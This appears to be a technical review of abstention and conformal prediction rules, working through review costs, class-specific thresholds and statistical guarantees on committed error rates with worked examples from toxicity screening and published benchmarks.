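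A shared α works this well only because the two classes in the uniform model are equally common and mirror each other. On SR-MMP, both classes had the same targets, and the sets missed similar shares of each, about 8% of the non-toxic molecules and 7% of the toxic ones. Because there are almost six times as many non-toxic molecules, this produced 70 false alarms but only 11 missed toxic molecules. If both mistakes are equally bad, the laboratory should be stricter about assigning "toxic" and more lenient about assigning "non-toxic", which requires a different α for each class.

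### More than two classes

Adding classes greatly increases the number of regions. Three solubility classes give up to eight regions, including the empty set, and with four possible actions in each, there are up to 65,536 rules. Many regions will contain only a few audited compounds, so their error shares will be uncertain. Zwart lists rare regions as a limitation and suggests pooling them or collecting more data on them.

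As classes are added, the number of kinds of mistake also grows faster than the number of thresholds. Two classes have two kinds of mistake and two thresholds, so separate targets could meet both caps exactly in the uniform model. Five classes have 20 kinds of mistake and only five thresholds, so a laboratory can control how often the sets miss each class, but not which wrong label members of that class get.

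Fumera and colleagues tested class-related thresholds on 10,944 pixels from optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England. Each pixel belonged to one of five classes (sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots). Their rule takes the most probable class and accepts it if its probability reaches the threshold for that class. A search procedure sets the thresholds, starting with values low enough to accept everything. It then repeatedly makes the threshold increase that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection, until it reaches the maximum rejection rate. The procedure may miss the best combination of thresholds.

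They compared this rule with Chow's for two classifiers, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network, at rejection rates from zero to 20%. The class-related thresholds gave higher accuracy among the accepted pixels for both classifiers.

The comparison favours the class-related thresholds, however, because the researchers chose them on the same 5,820 test pixels that they used to measure accuracy. Chow's rule is the special case in which all five thresholds are equal, so the best set of five can never do worse than the best single threshold on the data used to choose them. Five thresholds can also fit the quirks of a sample more closely than one, so part of the measured gain might disappear on new pixels. The researchers also prove that suitable thresholds exist for every rejection rate, but this doesn't show that a user can find them from a finite sample.

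## When do costs justify committing on singletons?

A coverage target does not account for the costs of mistakes and reviews. A toxicity screen has three such costs: c_FN for a missed toxic molecule (a false negative), c_FP for a false alarm (a false positive) and c_R for a review. Suppose first that the chemist always finds the right label, so a review costs only c_R.

If a share η of the molecules in a region are toxic, the expected cost per molecule is

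- η·c_FN for the label "non-toxic",
- (1 − η)·c_FP for the label "toxic",
- c_R for a review.

The laboratory should choose the smallest of these. Review is the cheapest action when

c_R/c_FN ≤ η ≤ 1 − c_R/c_FP.

A higher review price narrows this range from both ends. Zwart shows that the range is empty, so that no region can justify a review, once c_R exceeds

c_FN·c_FP / (c_FN + c_FP).

This limit is the expected cost of guessing in the least favourable region, where both labels have the same expected cost. If the two errors are equally serious, a review is worth at most half the cost of an error. If a missed toxic molecule costs as much as 10 false alarms, the limit is 10/11 (0.91) of the cost of a false alarm. The limit stays below the cost of one false alarm however serious a miss is, because the laboratory can always call a molecule "toxic" and risk only a false alarm. When reviews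 cost more than the limit, the laboratory should use an ordinary classifier that labels a molecule "toxic" if its probability of being toxic is at least c_FP/(c_FN + c_FP), which is 9% in this example.

### Which prices fit the rule?

Zwart also works in the other direction, taking commit-on-singletons as given and finding the prices at which each of its actions is the cheapest. Only the ratios between prices matter, so let a false alarm cost 1, a missed toxic molecule M and a review R. In the SR-MMP assay, toxic molecules make up 1.9% of the {non-toxic} singletons, 13.4% of the doublets and 60.2% of the {toxic} singletons. The rule then requires the following:

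- R ≥ 70/176 = 0.40, or the laboratory should review the {toxic} singletons;
- R ≥ (11/592)·M, or it should review the {non-toxic} singletons;
- R ≤ (31/232)·M, or it should call the doublets "non-toxic";
- R ≤ 201/232 = 0.87, or it should call the doublets "toxic".

Together these conditions confine M to a range that depends on R:

| Price of a review, R | Lowest M | Highest M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3.0 | 21.5 |
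| 0.60 | 4.5 | 32.3 |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 43.1 |
| 0.87 | 6.5 | 46.6 |

The rule therefore makes sense only if a review costs between 0.40 and 0.87 times as much as a false alarm, and a missed toxic molecule costs between about 3 and about 47 times as much as a false alarm.

Reviews probably cost less than this at many laboratories. Suppose R is 0.1 and M is 3. Per 1,000 molecules, commit-on-singletons then costs as much as 126 false alarms: 23 for reviews, 70 for false alarms and 33 for the 11 missed toxic molecules. Reviewing the {toxic} singletons as well adds 18 for reviews but removes the 70 for false alarms, so the total falls to 74.

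The lower limit on M is less certain than the one on R. In the estimates from the calibration data, 22% of the doublets are toxic instead of 13%. This reduces the lower limit on M from 3.0 to 1.8, but the one on R only from 0.40 to 0.38.

For NR-AR, the assay with few active compounds, the same calculation gives more extreme costs. A review must cost between 0.68 and 0.98 times as much as a false alarm, and a missed active compound must cost as much as 29 to 72 false alarms. The 72 could easily be far off because it depends on a cell with about one compound per 1,000. It is hard to imagine a laboratory where checking a compound costs nearly as much as wrongly flagging one.

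Sometimes no costs justify both committing on singletons and reviewing doublets. Zwart points out that for such costs to exist, the share of positives has to rise from the negative singletons to the doublets and from there to the positive singletons. The cautious setting in the solubility screen fails this condition because only about 9% of its {soluble} singletons were soluble, compared with about 20% of its doublets. Committing on those singletons is justified only if a review costs at least 0.91 times as much as a false "soluble" label, but reviewing the doublets is justified only if it costs at most 0.80 times as much. More data might restore the expected order.

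### Equal coverage, different prices

Two settings with the same coverage can suit opposite priorities. In the uniform model, a laboratory that reviews molecules with p between 0.10 and 0.40 has 81.5% coverage and a 30% workload, and so does one that reviews molecules with p between 0.60 and 0.90.

| Review band | Toxic molecules missed | False alarms | R must be | M must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
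| 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.5% | 18% | 0.30 to 0.75 | 4R to 20R |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 18% | 0.5% | 0.05 to 0.25 | 1.3R to 3.3R |

The lower band makes sense only if missing a toxic molecule is worse than a false alarm, and the upper band only if it is less bad, so no single weighting of the two errors justifies both settings. Coverage is the same for both because it counts the two errors equally.

When costs fall within the permitted range, each action is right for its region as a whole, but other cutoffs may still lower the total cost. If the probabilities are right, the laboratory should review every molecule with p between R/M and 1 − R. With R = 0.4 and M = 4, which are within the permitted range for the lower band, the best review band runs from 0.10 to 0.60. Widening the band to match reduces the cost per 1,000 molecules from the equivalent of 320 false alarms to 300.

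A user who knows the costs can therefore derive the coverage targets from them. In the uniform model, the best α is (R/M)² for the toxic class and R² for the non-toxic class. At the costs used here, these are 0.01 and 0.16, or 99% and 84% coverage. The customary 90% coverage for both classes would be optimal only by coincidence.

### The break-even price of a review

Singh and colleagues compare commit-on-singletons with a classifier that never abstains. Let E₀ be the average cost of that classifier's errors per case, E₁ the average cost of the errors that the conformal rule commits, and w the conformal rule's workload. The conformal rule costs E₁ + w·c_R in total, so it is cheaper if c_R is below

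c_R* = (E₀ − E₁)/w.

This is the saving in errors per review. Both error costs have the form π·c_FN·FNR + (1 − π)·c_FP·FPR, where π is the share of positives, FNR is the share of positives committed as negative, and FPR is the share of negatives committed as positive.

A rule can pass this test without being the best choice. At R = 0.1 and M = 3 on SR-MMP, commit-on-singletons has a cost of 126 per 1,000 molecules, compared with 196 for giving every region its lower-cost label. The rule that also reviews the {toxic} singletons has a cost of 74.

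Singh and colleagues tested the approach on 15 public datasets, including credit defaults, card fraud, hospital readmissions and truck failures. The rarer class made up 0.17% to 30% of cases. On each dataset, they combined seven kinds of model with three treatments of the probabilities and ten random splits, for 3,150 runs in total. Every run used a 90% coverage target and treated a missed positive as 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

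On average, class-conditional sets led to abstention on 38.3% of cases, at a mean cost per case equivalent to 0.143 false alarms. The classifier that never abstained had a mean cost of 0.340, although its cutoff accounted for the error costs.

This comparison almost certainly treats reviews as free. Reviews contribute 0.383 times the cost of one review to a total of 0.143, so the review cost was at most 0.37. A more cautious variant abstained on 71.9% of cases at a mean cost of 0.021, so if both used the same review cost, it was at most 0.03. Of the review costs listed in the paper's experimental settings (0, 0.5, 1 and 2), only 0 is low enough. But with free reviews and perfect reviewers, the lowest-cost policy is to review every case, at a total cost of zero.

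The averages are more informative when they include the price of reviews. The last two columns below add the abstention rate times the review price to the published cost, assuming that the published cost excludes reviews.

| Rule | Abstentions | Published cost | Cost if R = 0.5 | Cost if R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain, cost-tuned cutoff | 0% | 0.340 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Pooled sets | 12.5% | 0.413 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
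| Class-conditional sets | 38.3% | 0.143 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| More cautious variant | 71.9% | 0.021 | 0.38 | 0.74 |

On these figures, the cautious variant has the lowest cost when the review cost is at most about 0.36. The ordinary class-conditional rule has the lowest cost from there to 0.51, and the classifier that never abstains has the lowest cost above that.

The rule with pooled sets does worse than the classifier that never abstains, even when reviews are free. Its cutoffs are equally far from 0.5, but when a missed positive counts as much as 10 false alarms, the best cutoff is 1/11, or about 0.09. The rule can therefore label a case "negative" when it has a 20% chance of being positive. The expected loss is then equal to 2 false alarms, compared with 0.8 for the label "positive". The pooled sets contained the true label for only 30.5% of positives.

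At a review cost of 0.5, Singh and colleagues report a mean cost of 0.313 for the cautious variant, 39% lower than the 0.510 they report for the cost-tuned classifier. But the cost-tuned classifier never abstains, so it has no review costs and its mean cost should have stayed at 0.340, which would make the reduction only 8%.

The truck results are doubtful for a similar reason. The cautious variant sent 34.1% of cases to technicians and reduced costs by 65.3% compared with the cost-tuned classifier. Only 1.7% of cases were failures, so always predicting "no failure" would cost 0.17 per case. At a review price of 0.5, the reviews alone would also cost about 0.17 per case. The reported saving therefore requires either much cheaper reviews or a baseline that cost more than always predicting "no failure".

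The baseline was probably poor in some runs. When a missed positive counted as 50 false alarms instead of 5, the reported break-even value of a review rose from 0.82 to 4.35 false alarms. With a well-tuned classifier, a review could never be worth more than one false alarm, because calling the case positive instead would add at most one. So the estimated probabilities were probably badly off at the very low cutoffs needed when missed positives count so heavily. If so, better probabilities would provide some of the benefit credited to abstention, without any reviewers.

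### Reviewers who make mistakes

If a reviewer gets a share ε of cases wrong, whatever their true label, the cost of a review rises to

c_R + ε(η·c_FN + (1 − η)·c_FP).

This can reverse the decision. The table gives costs per molecule for SR-MMP with R = 0.1 and M = 10.

| Prediction set | Cheapest label | Review by a perfect chemist | Review by a chemist who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
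| {non-toxic} | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| {non-toxic, toxic} | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| {toxic} | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

If the chemist were perfect, the laboratory should review everything. With a fallible chemist, committing on singletons has the lowest total cost, even though a review costs far less than the earlier minimum of 0.40. Of the 176 {toxic} singletons per 1,000 molecules, 106 are toxic, and the chemist would wrongly clear about 11 of them. Those mistakes cost as much as 106 false alarms, whereas accepting the labels causes 70 false alarms.

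Singh and colleagues find that deferral saves money if reviewers are wrong in fewer than 18% of cases. They don't tie this limit to a particular review price. If about a fifth of the deferred cases were positive, an 18% error rate would cancel the whole difference between 0.340 and 0.143, even with free reviews. The limit would therefore be lower for a team that pays its reviewers.

Reviewers' accuracy depends on what they know. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, distinguish experts who have information the model lacks from those who don't. When people and statistical models have the same information, studies since the 1950s have found that people tend to do worse on average. A chemist who looks at the same molecular structure as the model may therefore add little on doublets, but running a laboratory test would provide new evidence. Calling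 every SR-MMP doublet "non-toxic" is wrong 13.4% of the time, so if both types of error are equally serious, a chemist with a higher error rate would make the results worse.

There is little direct evidence on how accurately people decide the cases a model defers. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. The trial tested the sets as an aid to human judgement and didn't measure accuracy on deferred cases. The benefit also may not carry over to a two-class screen. People can use the size of a conformal set to judge how uncertain the model is, but every doublet in the chemist's queue contains the same two labels.

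Hullman and colleagues argue that a prediction set leaves the best decision undefined, because it doesn't show which of its labels is more likely. In an image-labelling study, some people chose a label and then checked whether it was in the set, while others first used the set to narrow down the options. A person could also treat all the labels in the set as equally likely, which for an SR-MMP doublet would put the chance of toxicity at 50% instead of 13%. With M = 3, a chemist with no other information would then answer "toxic", at a true expected cost of 0.87, compared with 0.40 for "non-toxic". Choosing the label with the least bad worst case would also lead to "toxic".

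Zwart offers the region–class table as a remedy. Chemists who know that 31 of every 232 doublets are toxic at least start from the correct base rate. A laboratory can also measure ε directly by mixing doublets with known labels into the queue. It should repeat the measurement at realistic workloads, since Singh and colleagues warn that many deferred cases may tire reviewers and raise their error rate.

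### A fixed number of reviews

A laboratory with salaried chemists often has a fixed number of reviews and no meaningful price for each one. It should use them where each saves the most. With perfect reviewers, a review in SR-MMP saves 0.40 on a {toxic} singleton, 0.019M on a {non-toxic} singleton, and the smaller of 0.134M and 0.87 on a doublet. Doublets should therefore be reviewed first if M is between about 3 and 47. If the laboratory can do exactly 232 reviews per 1,000 molecules, commit-on-singletons is the best rule for these regions throughout that range.

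Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that Chow's rule, with the threshold applied to the lowest expected loss of any label, is optimal for three versions of the problem. The first minimises total cost for a given cost of review, the second minimises the committed error rate under a cap on workload, and the third minimises workload under a cap on the committed error rate. For cases exactly at the threshold, the choice between committing and abstaining may need to be random.

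A review price, a workload cap and an error cap differ only in how the user finds the threshold. With a review price, the threshold equals that price. Under a workload cap, the user commits on cases in order of increasing risk until the remaining cases fit the review capacity. Under an error cap, the user continues until the average risk of the committed cases reaches the cap. In the uniform model with equally serious errors, a review price of 0.20, a workload cap of 60% and an error cap of 10% all give a threshold of 0.20. The riskiest committed molecule then has a 20% chance of error, twice the error cap, because the cap applies to the average.

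If later batches contain more ambiguous molecules and the laboratory resets its threshold, it will make more errors under a workload cap and need more reviews under an error cap.

The review team also needs spare capacity. Singh and colleagues model the reviewers as a queue, which grows without limit unless cases arrive more slowly than the team can handle them. Suppose 232 doublets arrive per day and each chemist can review 60. Four chemists can handle 240 per day, but because arrivals and review times are random, about 27 molecules would be waiting on average. With five chemists, about two would be waiting. If the share of doublets rose from 23.2% to 24%, the queue for four chemists would grow without limit.

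When reviewers are overloaded, Singh and colleagues suggest raising α to shrink the sets. This reduces the workload only while abstentions come from doublets, because empty sets become more common as α rises.

### More than two classes

With K classes, each kind of error may have a different cost. The method is still to find the label with the lowest expected cost in each region, and to review the region if a review costs less. The most common label in a region accounts for at least 1/K of its cases, so if every error costs 1, committing to that label has an expected cost of at most 1 − 1/K per case. A review that costs more than this is never justified. The limit is 1/2 with two classes, 2/3 with three and 9/10 with ten.

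The set can also make review take less work or be more accurate, because it may exclude most of the labels. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the prediction set. But reviewers who must choose from the set can't correct a case whose set omits the true label. In the earlier example with three solubility classes, 50 of the 490 sets with several labels omitted the true label, so such a reviewer would be wrong on at least 10% of those 490 cases.

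## Can the error rate on committed cases be guaranteed?

A laboratory can guarantee the error rate on committed cases if it has enough labelled molecules and the model's most confident labels are accurate enough. A coverage target alone doesn't guarantee that rate because it limits errors only as a share of all cases, so the guarantee has to be based on the committed cases.

### The selection effect

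The proof of the coverage guarantee assumes that a new molecule's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. This is true of a molecule drawn at random from the stream, but the rule selects committed molecules because the model is confident about them. The calibration set also includes molecules the model is unsure about, so the committed molecules are not exchangeable with the whole calibration set.

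One remedy is to compare the molecules on which the rule commits only with the calibration molecules on which it would also commit. This works if the laboratory fixed the rule before it looked at the calibration labels. If it tried many thresholds and kept the one with the fewest errors, the low error count was partly luck, and the error rate on future molecules will probably be higher.

### Testing thresholds on held-out cases

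The most direct method allows for this luck by having the user choose a target error rate and an accepted risk δ that an unlucky sample will make a bad threshold look good.

1. Take labelled cases that played no part in training, and list some candidate thresholds for the model's confidence.
2. At each threshold, count the cases on which the rule would commit (m) and the wrong labels among them (e).
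3. Compute an upper bound b on the committed error rate. This is the error rate at which e or fewer errors among m cases would have a probability of only δ:

   Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to e.

4. If there are several thresholds, correct for the number of attempts so that the total risk stays at δ.
5. Keep the least cautious threshold whose bound is no higher than the target.

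If there are no errors, only the term for j = 0 remains, and the equation becomes (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. For b = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this gives m = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4. To show at 95% confidence that the error rate is under 5%, the laboratory therefore needs 59 committed molecules with no errors. It needs 93 if there is one error and 124 if there are two. For a 1% target, it needs 299 with no errors.

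The correction in step 4 matters because a rule with a true error rate of 5% still has about a 5% chance of getting all 59 molecules right. If the laboratory tested 20 such rules on separate samples, the chance that at least one would pass is 63%. Thresholds tested on the same molecules give overlapping results, so the risk still grows with the number of thresholds, but more slowly.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied this approach to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They use binary search, moving to a stricter threshold when the bound is too high and a looser one otherwise. With 1,000 labelled cases the search takes 10 steps, so each step gets a tenth of δ, and the minimum number of error-free cases rises from 59 to 104. Their proof treats the threshold at each step as fixed in advance, but from the second step on it depends on error counts from the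 same data, so dividing δ by 10 may not be enough.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by listing all the thresholds beforehand and testing, for each one, the hypothesis that its error rate is above the target. It offers several corrections for testing many thresholds. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, so a list of 1,000 would require 194 error-free cases. Fixed-sequence testing starts with the strictest threshold, moves towards looser ones and stops at the first failure. It can test each threshold at the full δ because a bad threshold can be accepted only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

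Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 held-out molecules, a 5% target and δ = 0.05:

| Confidence threshold | Committed | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.90 | 320 | 8 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.85 | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.80 | 480 | 19 | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.75 | 560 | 31 | 5.5% | 7.4% |

Fixed-sequence testing stops at a threshold of 0.85, so the laboratory uses 0.90 and has a workload of 68%. At 0.85 the observed error rate is below the 5% target, but 400 molecules are too few to rule out a true rate above it. With a Bonferroni correction for five thresholds, the bound at 0.90 would be 5.4%, so the laboratory would have to use 0.95, with a workload of 80%.

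A fixed sequence can also stop too early because the strictest thresholds leave very few cases to count. In an ImageNet test with a 15% target and δ = 0.10, Angelopoulos and colleagues skipped thresholds that left fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images. By the binomial formula, a threshold with one error needs at least 25 images to pass.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their search on photographs in 10, 100 and 1,000 categories (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), with δ = 0.001. They used about 5,000 labelled images to choose each threshold for the CIFAR collections and about 25,000 for ImageNet. Some of the results on separate test images were:

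| Images | Target error rate | Measured error rate | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 4.1% | 55.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 4.7% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.6% | 74.2% |

The measured error rate stayed below the computed bound in all 38 tests that they report.

Small samples limit the accuracy that can be guaranteed. Mehrtens and colleagues, who recommend this method over selecting singletons, tried it on their skin and tissue images. Once they rejected more than a certain share of the images, the accuracy they could guarantee began to fall because too few images remained to support it. On the tissue images, they could guarantee a higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000. Even if there are no errors in 300 committed images, we can't conclude with 95% confidence that the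 error rate is much below 1%.

The method also works if the candidates are commit-on-singletons rules with different coverage targets instead of plain confidence thresholds, provided the laboratory computes the conformal thresholds on one set of molecules and counts the errors on another.

The laboratory can also count errors separately for each predicted label and accept a setting only if every label passes. *Learn then Test* shows that this needs no further correction, so the minimum for a 5% target is 59 error-free cases per label. In the NR-AR assay, the classifier labelled 88 of every 1,000 molecules "active", so collecting 59 "active" labels would take about 670 molecules. The rule would fail anyway, because 68% of those labels were wrong. With ten classes, the laboratory would need at least 590 committed cases.

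### Accepting a case without choosing one label

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) uses two thresholds. An acceptance threshold on the model's confidence selects the cases that get a prediction set, and a label threshold determines how many labels each set contains. The user specifies the minimum share of cases to accept and the highest miss rate α allowed among the accepted cases.

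Their method relies on accepted cases remaining exchangeable if the selection treats the new case exactly like the calibration cases. The SCRC-T variant therefore includes the new case in the selection. Suppose a laboratory has 19 calibration molecules and one new molecule, and wants to accept 70%. It ranks all 20 by confidence and accepts the top 14. If the new molecule is one of them, the other 13 come from the calibration set, and the new molecule's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 14.

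The laboratory then builds the prediction set from those 13 scores in the usual way. For α = 0.10 the threshold is the largest of them, and the set contains the true label with probability 13/14, or 93%. (The published formula rounds up where it should round down. Here it would allow one miss among the 13 and use the second-largest score, which gives a probability of only 12/14, or 86%.)

SCRC-T has to repeat this calculation for every new molecule, and its guarantee is an average over calibration samples. SCRC-I computes both thresholds once. It subtracts a safety margin from the measured acceptance rate and adds a safety margin to the measured errors, so that the miss rate among accepted cases is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. Xu and colleagues also suggest searching for the acceptance threshold that gives the smallest sets, but note that their main theorem doesn't cover a threshold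 chosen this way.

They tested both variants on CIFAR-10 and on retinal photographs with five grades of diabetic eye disease, repeating each experiment 100 times. The variants performed almost identically. With 70% acceptance, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, SCRC-I had a miss rate of 9.6% on CIFAR-10 and an average of 2.4 labels per accepted set. On the retinal images, where the loss took the order of the grades into account, accepted sets averaged 2.6 labels. Four confidence measures all met the targets but gave sets of different sizes.

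The 9.6% miss rate is suspiciously close to the target. With 10,000 calibration images, the published formulas would allow a miss rate of at most about 7.9% among the accepted calibration images, even if the user considered only one pair of thresholds. The experiments therefore probably used a smaller safety margin than the proof requires.

For a screening laboratory, the main limitation is that an accepted case may still have two or three possible labels, and someone has to choose among them before committing. If the laboratory commits only on the accepted cases with a single label, the 10% limit no longer applies to the labels it uses, because it has made a further selection. The large sets on CIFAR-10 probably also reflect a weak classifier, since Geifman and El-Yaniv's network gave single labels to 79% of the same kind of images with an error rate of 0.9%.

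### The false coverage rate

Another approach is to use a higher confidence level for the prediction sets when fewer of them will be reported. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) considers a batch of m new cases from which the user reports only the "informative" sets. With two classes, a set can count as informative if it excludes at least one label. If no set is empty, reporting such a set means committing to the one remaining label. The false coverage rate is the expected share of reported sets that miss the true label, with the share counted as zero when no sets are reported.

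Their basic procedure, InfoSP, has three steps.

1. For each new case, find q, the smallest α at which its prediction set is informative.
2. Sort the q values and find the largest number s for which the s-th smallest is at most αs/m.
3. Report those s cases, with prediction sets built at the stricter level αs/m.

Suppose α = 0.10 and ten molecules have q values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.07, 0.12, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. The fifth value, 0.04, is below its limit of 0.05, but the sixth, 0.07, is above its limit of 0.06, and all the later values also exceed their limits. The laboratory therefore commits on five molecules, at level 0.05. An ordinary conformal classifier with α = 0.10 would commit on six.

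The stricter level compensates for the selection. Sets built at level 0.05 should miss the true label for at most 5% of all molecules. Even if all the misses fall in the half that the laboratory reports, they make up at most 10% of that half. The full proof is harder because the number of reports depends on the same calibration scores as the sets.

Gazin and colleagues also let the user define informative sets as those that exclude a chosen class. With two classes, excluding "toxic" means committing to "non-toxic", so running the procedure once for each label limits the expected share of errors among predictions of that label. With class-conditional calibration, the limit still holds if toxic molecules become more or less common, provided the mix of molecules within each class doesn't change.

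The procedure applies a strict correction when few cases are reportable. To report 28 of 1,000 NR-AR molecules as "active" with α = 0.10, the laboratory would need a level of 0.0028, and no q value can be that small with fewer than 357 inactive calibration molecules. A variant called InfoSCOP first uses part of the calibration data to remove unpromising cases from the new batch and the rest of the calibration set. This can make the correction much milder when the user is looking for one class. Gazin and colleagues found that it may not help when sets only have to exclude some label.

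*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* looks for the most useful reports that meet the same limit. If only singletons count as informative and all are equally valuable, its rule reduces to Chow's rule. A version for cases that arrive one at a time picks the loosest threshold at which

(1 + e) / (1 + m) ≤ α,

where m and e are the commitments and errors in the calibration data. In the earlier example with a 5% target, the threshold of 0.80 passes, since 20/481 is 4.2%. The workload would be 52%, compared with 68% under fixed-sequence testing.

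However, the guarantee is weaker. For a single future case, the false coverage rate is the committed error mass, the probability that the rule commits and is wrong. The paper establishes control of the committed error rate for this version only as the training and calibration samples grow large.

Batch size matters for the same reason. For a fixed rule, the false coverage rate equals the committed error rate times the probability of at least one commitment in the batch. If a rule commits in one batch out of five and half of its commitments are wrong, its false coverage rate is 10%. In large batches the two rates are nearly equal.

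### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

All these methods assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption for users who learn the true label after each decision. Its method, OnlineSCI, raises the threshold after errors and lowers it after correct answers.

A simple version with a fixed step size γ shows why this works. The rule commits when the model's confidence is above q. A wrong commitment raises q by γ(1 − α), a correct one lowers it by γα, and an abstention leaves it unchanged. After S commitments and E errors, q has risen by γ(E − αS). The rule stops committing once q reaches 1, so q can't rise far above 1, and E can't exceed αS by much. If q starts at 0.5, γ is 0.05 and α is 0.10, E exceeds αS by at most 10.9. A run of 1,000 commitments therefore contains at most 110 errors,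 whatever cases arrive and in whatever order.

A limit on the running total would still allow an error rate of 20% in one month and zero in the next. OnlineSCI therefore reduces its step size as commitments accumulate. Humbert and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on a stable stream, the error rate of each new commitment also approaches the target. They show that some probability of failure is unavoidable when the threshold determines which cases the rule selects. In the simple version, for example, the rule stops committing once q rises above 1, so q never comes down again.

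In forecasting, true labels often arrive without extra work, as in the electricity-price data that Humbert and colleagues use. To get them, a toxicity laboratory would have to test every molecule it commits on, which would defeat the purpose of the screen.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, a method for deciding when a language model should reply "I don't know". It needs only a thumbs up or down on the answers given. ExAUL gives a weight to each of 1,000 thresholds, draws one at random in proportion to the weights, and has the model answer if its confidence reaches that threshold. It then adjusts the weights using a loss that penalises both errors and abstentions.

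Each rating applies to many thresholds at once. If an answer with confidence 0.7 is wrong, every threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same error. Lee and colleagues use this fact to get a bound that shrinks at the same rate as if the system saw the correct answer every time. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing the earlier decisions.

The bound is loose, though. It guarantees only that the error rate is below about 19% when the target is 5%, δ = 0.05, and half of 30,000 questions are answered.

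Lee and colleagues also tested ExAUL on streams of 60,000 questions that mixed an easier and a harder set, with a target error rate of 10%. GPT-5.4's error rate on the questions it answered was 7.0% when a steady 20% of the stream came from the harder set, and 13.8% when 80% did. Across the mixed streams, error rates were about 16–21% on the harder set and 5–7% on the easier one, because the guarantee covers the stream as a whole and not each set separately. A smaller language model rated the answers, and it agreed with human annotators in about 92% of the cases checked. With a 10% target, disagreement in the other 8% is enough to make the true error rate quite different from the measured one.

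### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Type of guarantee | What it covers | Labelled data | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial threshold search | High probability | All commitments, or each predicted label | At least 59 committed cases for 5% at 95% confidence | Large increase with small samples |
| SCRC-T | Average | Accepted sets of any size | At least 9 accepted cases for α = 0.10 | User sets the share accepted, but larger sets still need review |
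| SCRC-I | High probability | Accepted sets of any size | Usually thousands of cases | As for SCRC-T |
| InfoSP | Average | All reports, or each predicted label | At least 1/(α × share reported) − 1 cases | Large increase if few cases are reportable |
| OnlineSCI | Holds for every sequence | All commitments so far | True label after each decision | Rises after errors |
| ExAUL | High probability | All answers in the stream | A rating for each answer | Rises after errors |

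An average guarantee suits an organisation that calibrates many separate screens, because lucky and unlucky calibration samples balance out. A laboratory that calibrates once and keeps the same rule for a year may have drawn an unlucky sample, so it has more reason to accept the drawbacks of a high-probability guarantee.

Guaranteeing the error rate from a finite sample adds to the workload. In the uniform model, a 10% target requires a workload of 60% if the error rates are known exactly. If the error counts in a sample of 1,000 molecules match their expected values, the formula (1 + e)/(1 + m) gives a workload of 61%, while the binomial bound at 95% confidence gives 72%. With 10,000 molecules, the binomial figure falls to 63%.

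### When no threshold meets the target

Sometimes a suitable threshold exists but the laboratory can't prove it. In the uniform model, a committed error rate of 0.1% is possible if the rule commits on only 0.4% of molecules. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence, the laboratory would need at least 2,995 error-free commitments, which would require about 750,000 labelled molecules.

Sometimes no such threshold exists. If no label for any molecule has more than a 92% chance of being right, no rule that commits can have an error rate of 5%. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* proves in general that the only valid choice is then to report nothing. Faulty reference labels can have the same effect. If 6% of the held-out labels are wrong at random, even a perfect two-class model will appear to be wrong 6% of the time at every threshold.

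*Learn then Test* returns no threshold when none passes. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search always returns a threshold and its bound, so the user has to check that the bound meets the target.

A method can also return no threshold even though a good one exists. Fixed-sequence testing stops immediately if the most confident predictions include a cluster of errors, even if a looser threshold would pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow the search to start from several points, each with its own share of δ.

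The optimised method for informative sets has a different limitation, because it never requires an estimated probability above 1 − α to commit. With a 10% target, it must commit either on every molecule whose most likely label has an estimated probability of at least 90% or on none. If the model is overconfident and 12% of those labels are wrong, the method will normally report nothing, even if a threshold of 0.97 would have met the target.

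## Do conformal rules beat plain confidence thresholds?

Conformal rules have rarely beaten well-tuned plain thresholds at similar workloads. With two classes they can gain little, because both kinds of rule apply cutoffs to the same probability and differ only in how the user chooses those cutoffs. With a different α for each class, the conformal method can produce almost any pair of cutoffs, including those of a tuned threshold rule.

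The choice of cutoffs can still matter a lot. In the earlier cost example for the uniform model, the best cutoffs had a total cost equal to 300 false alarms per 1,000 molecules, compared with 397 for the usual 90% target for both classes.

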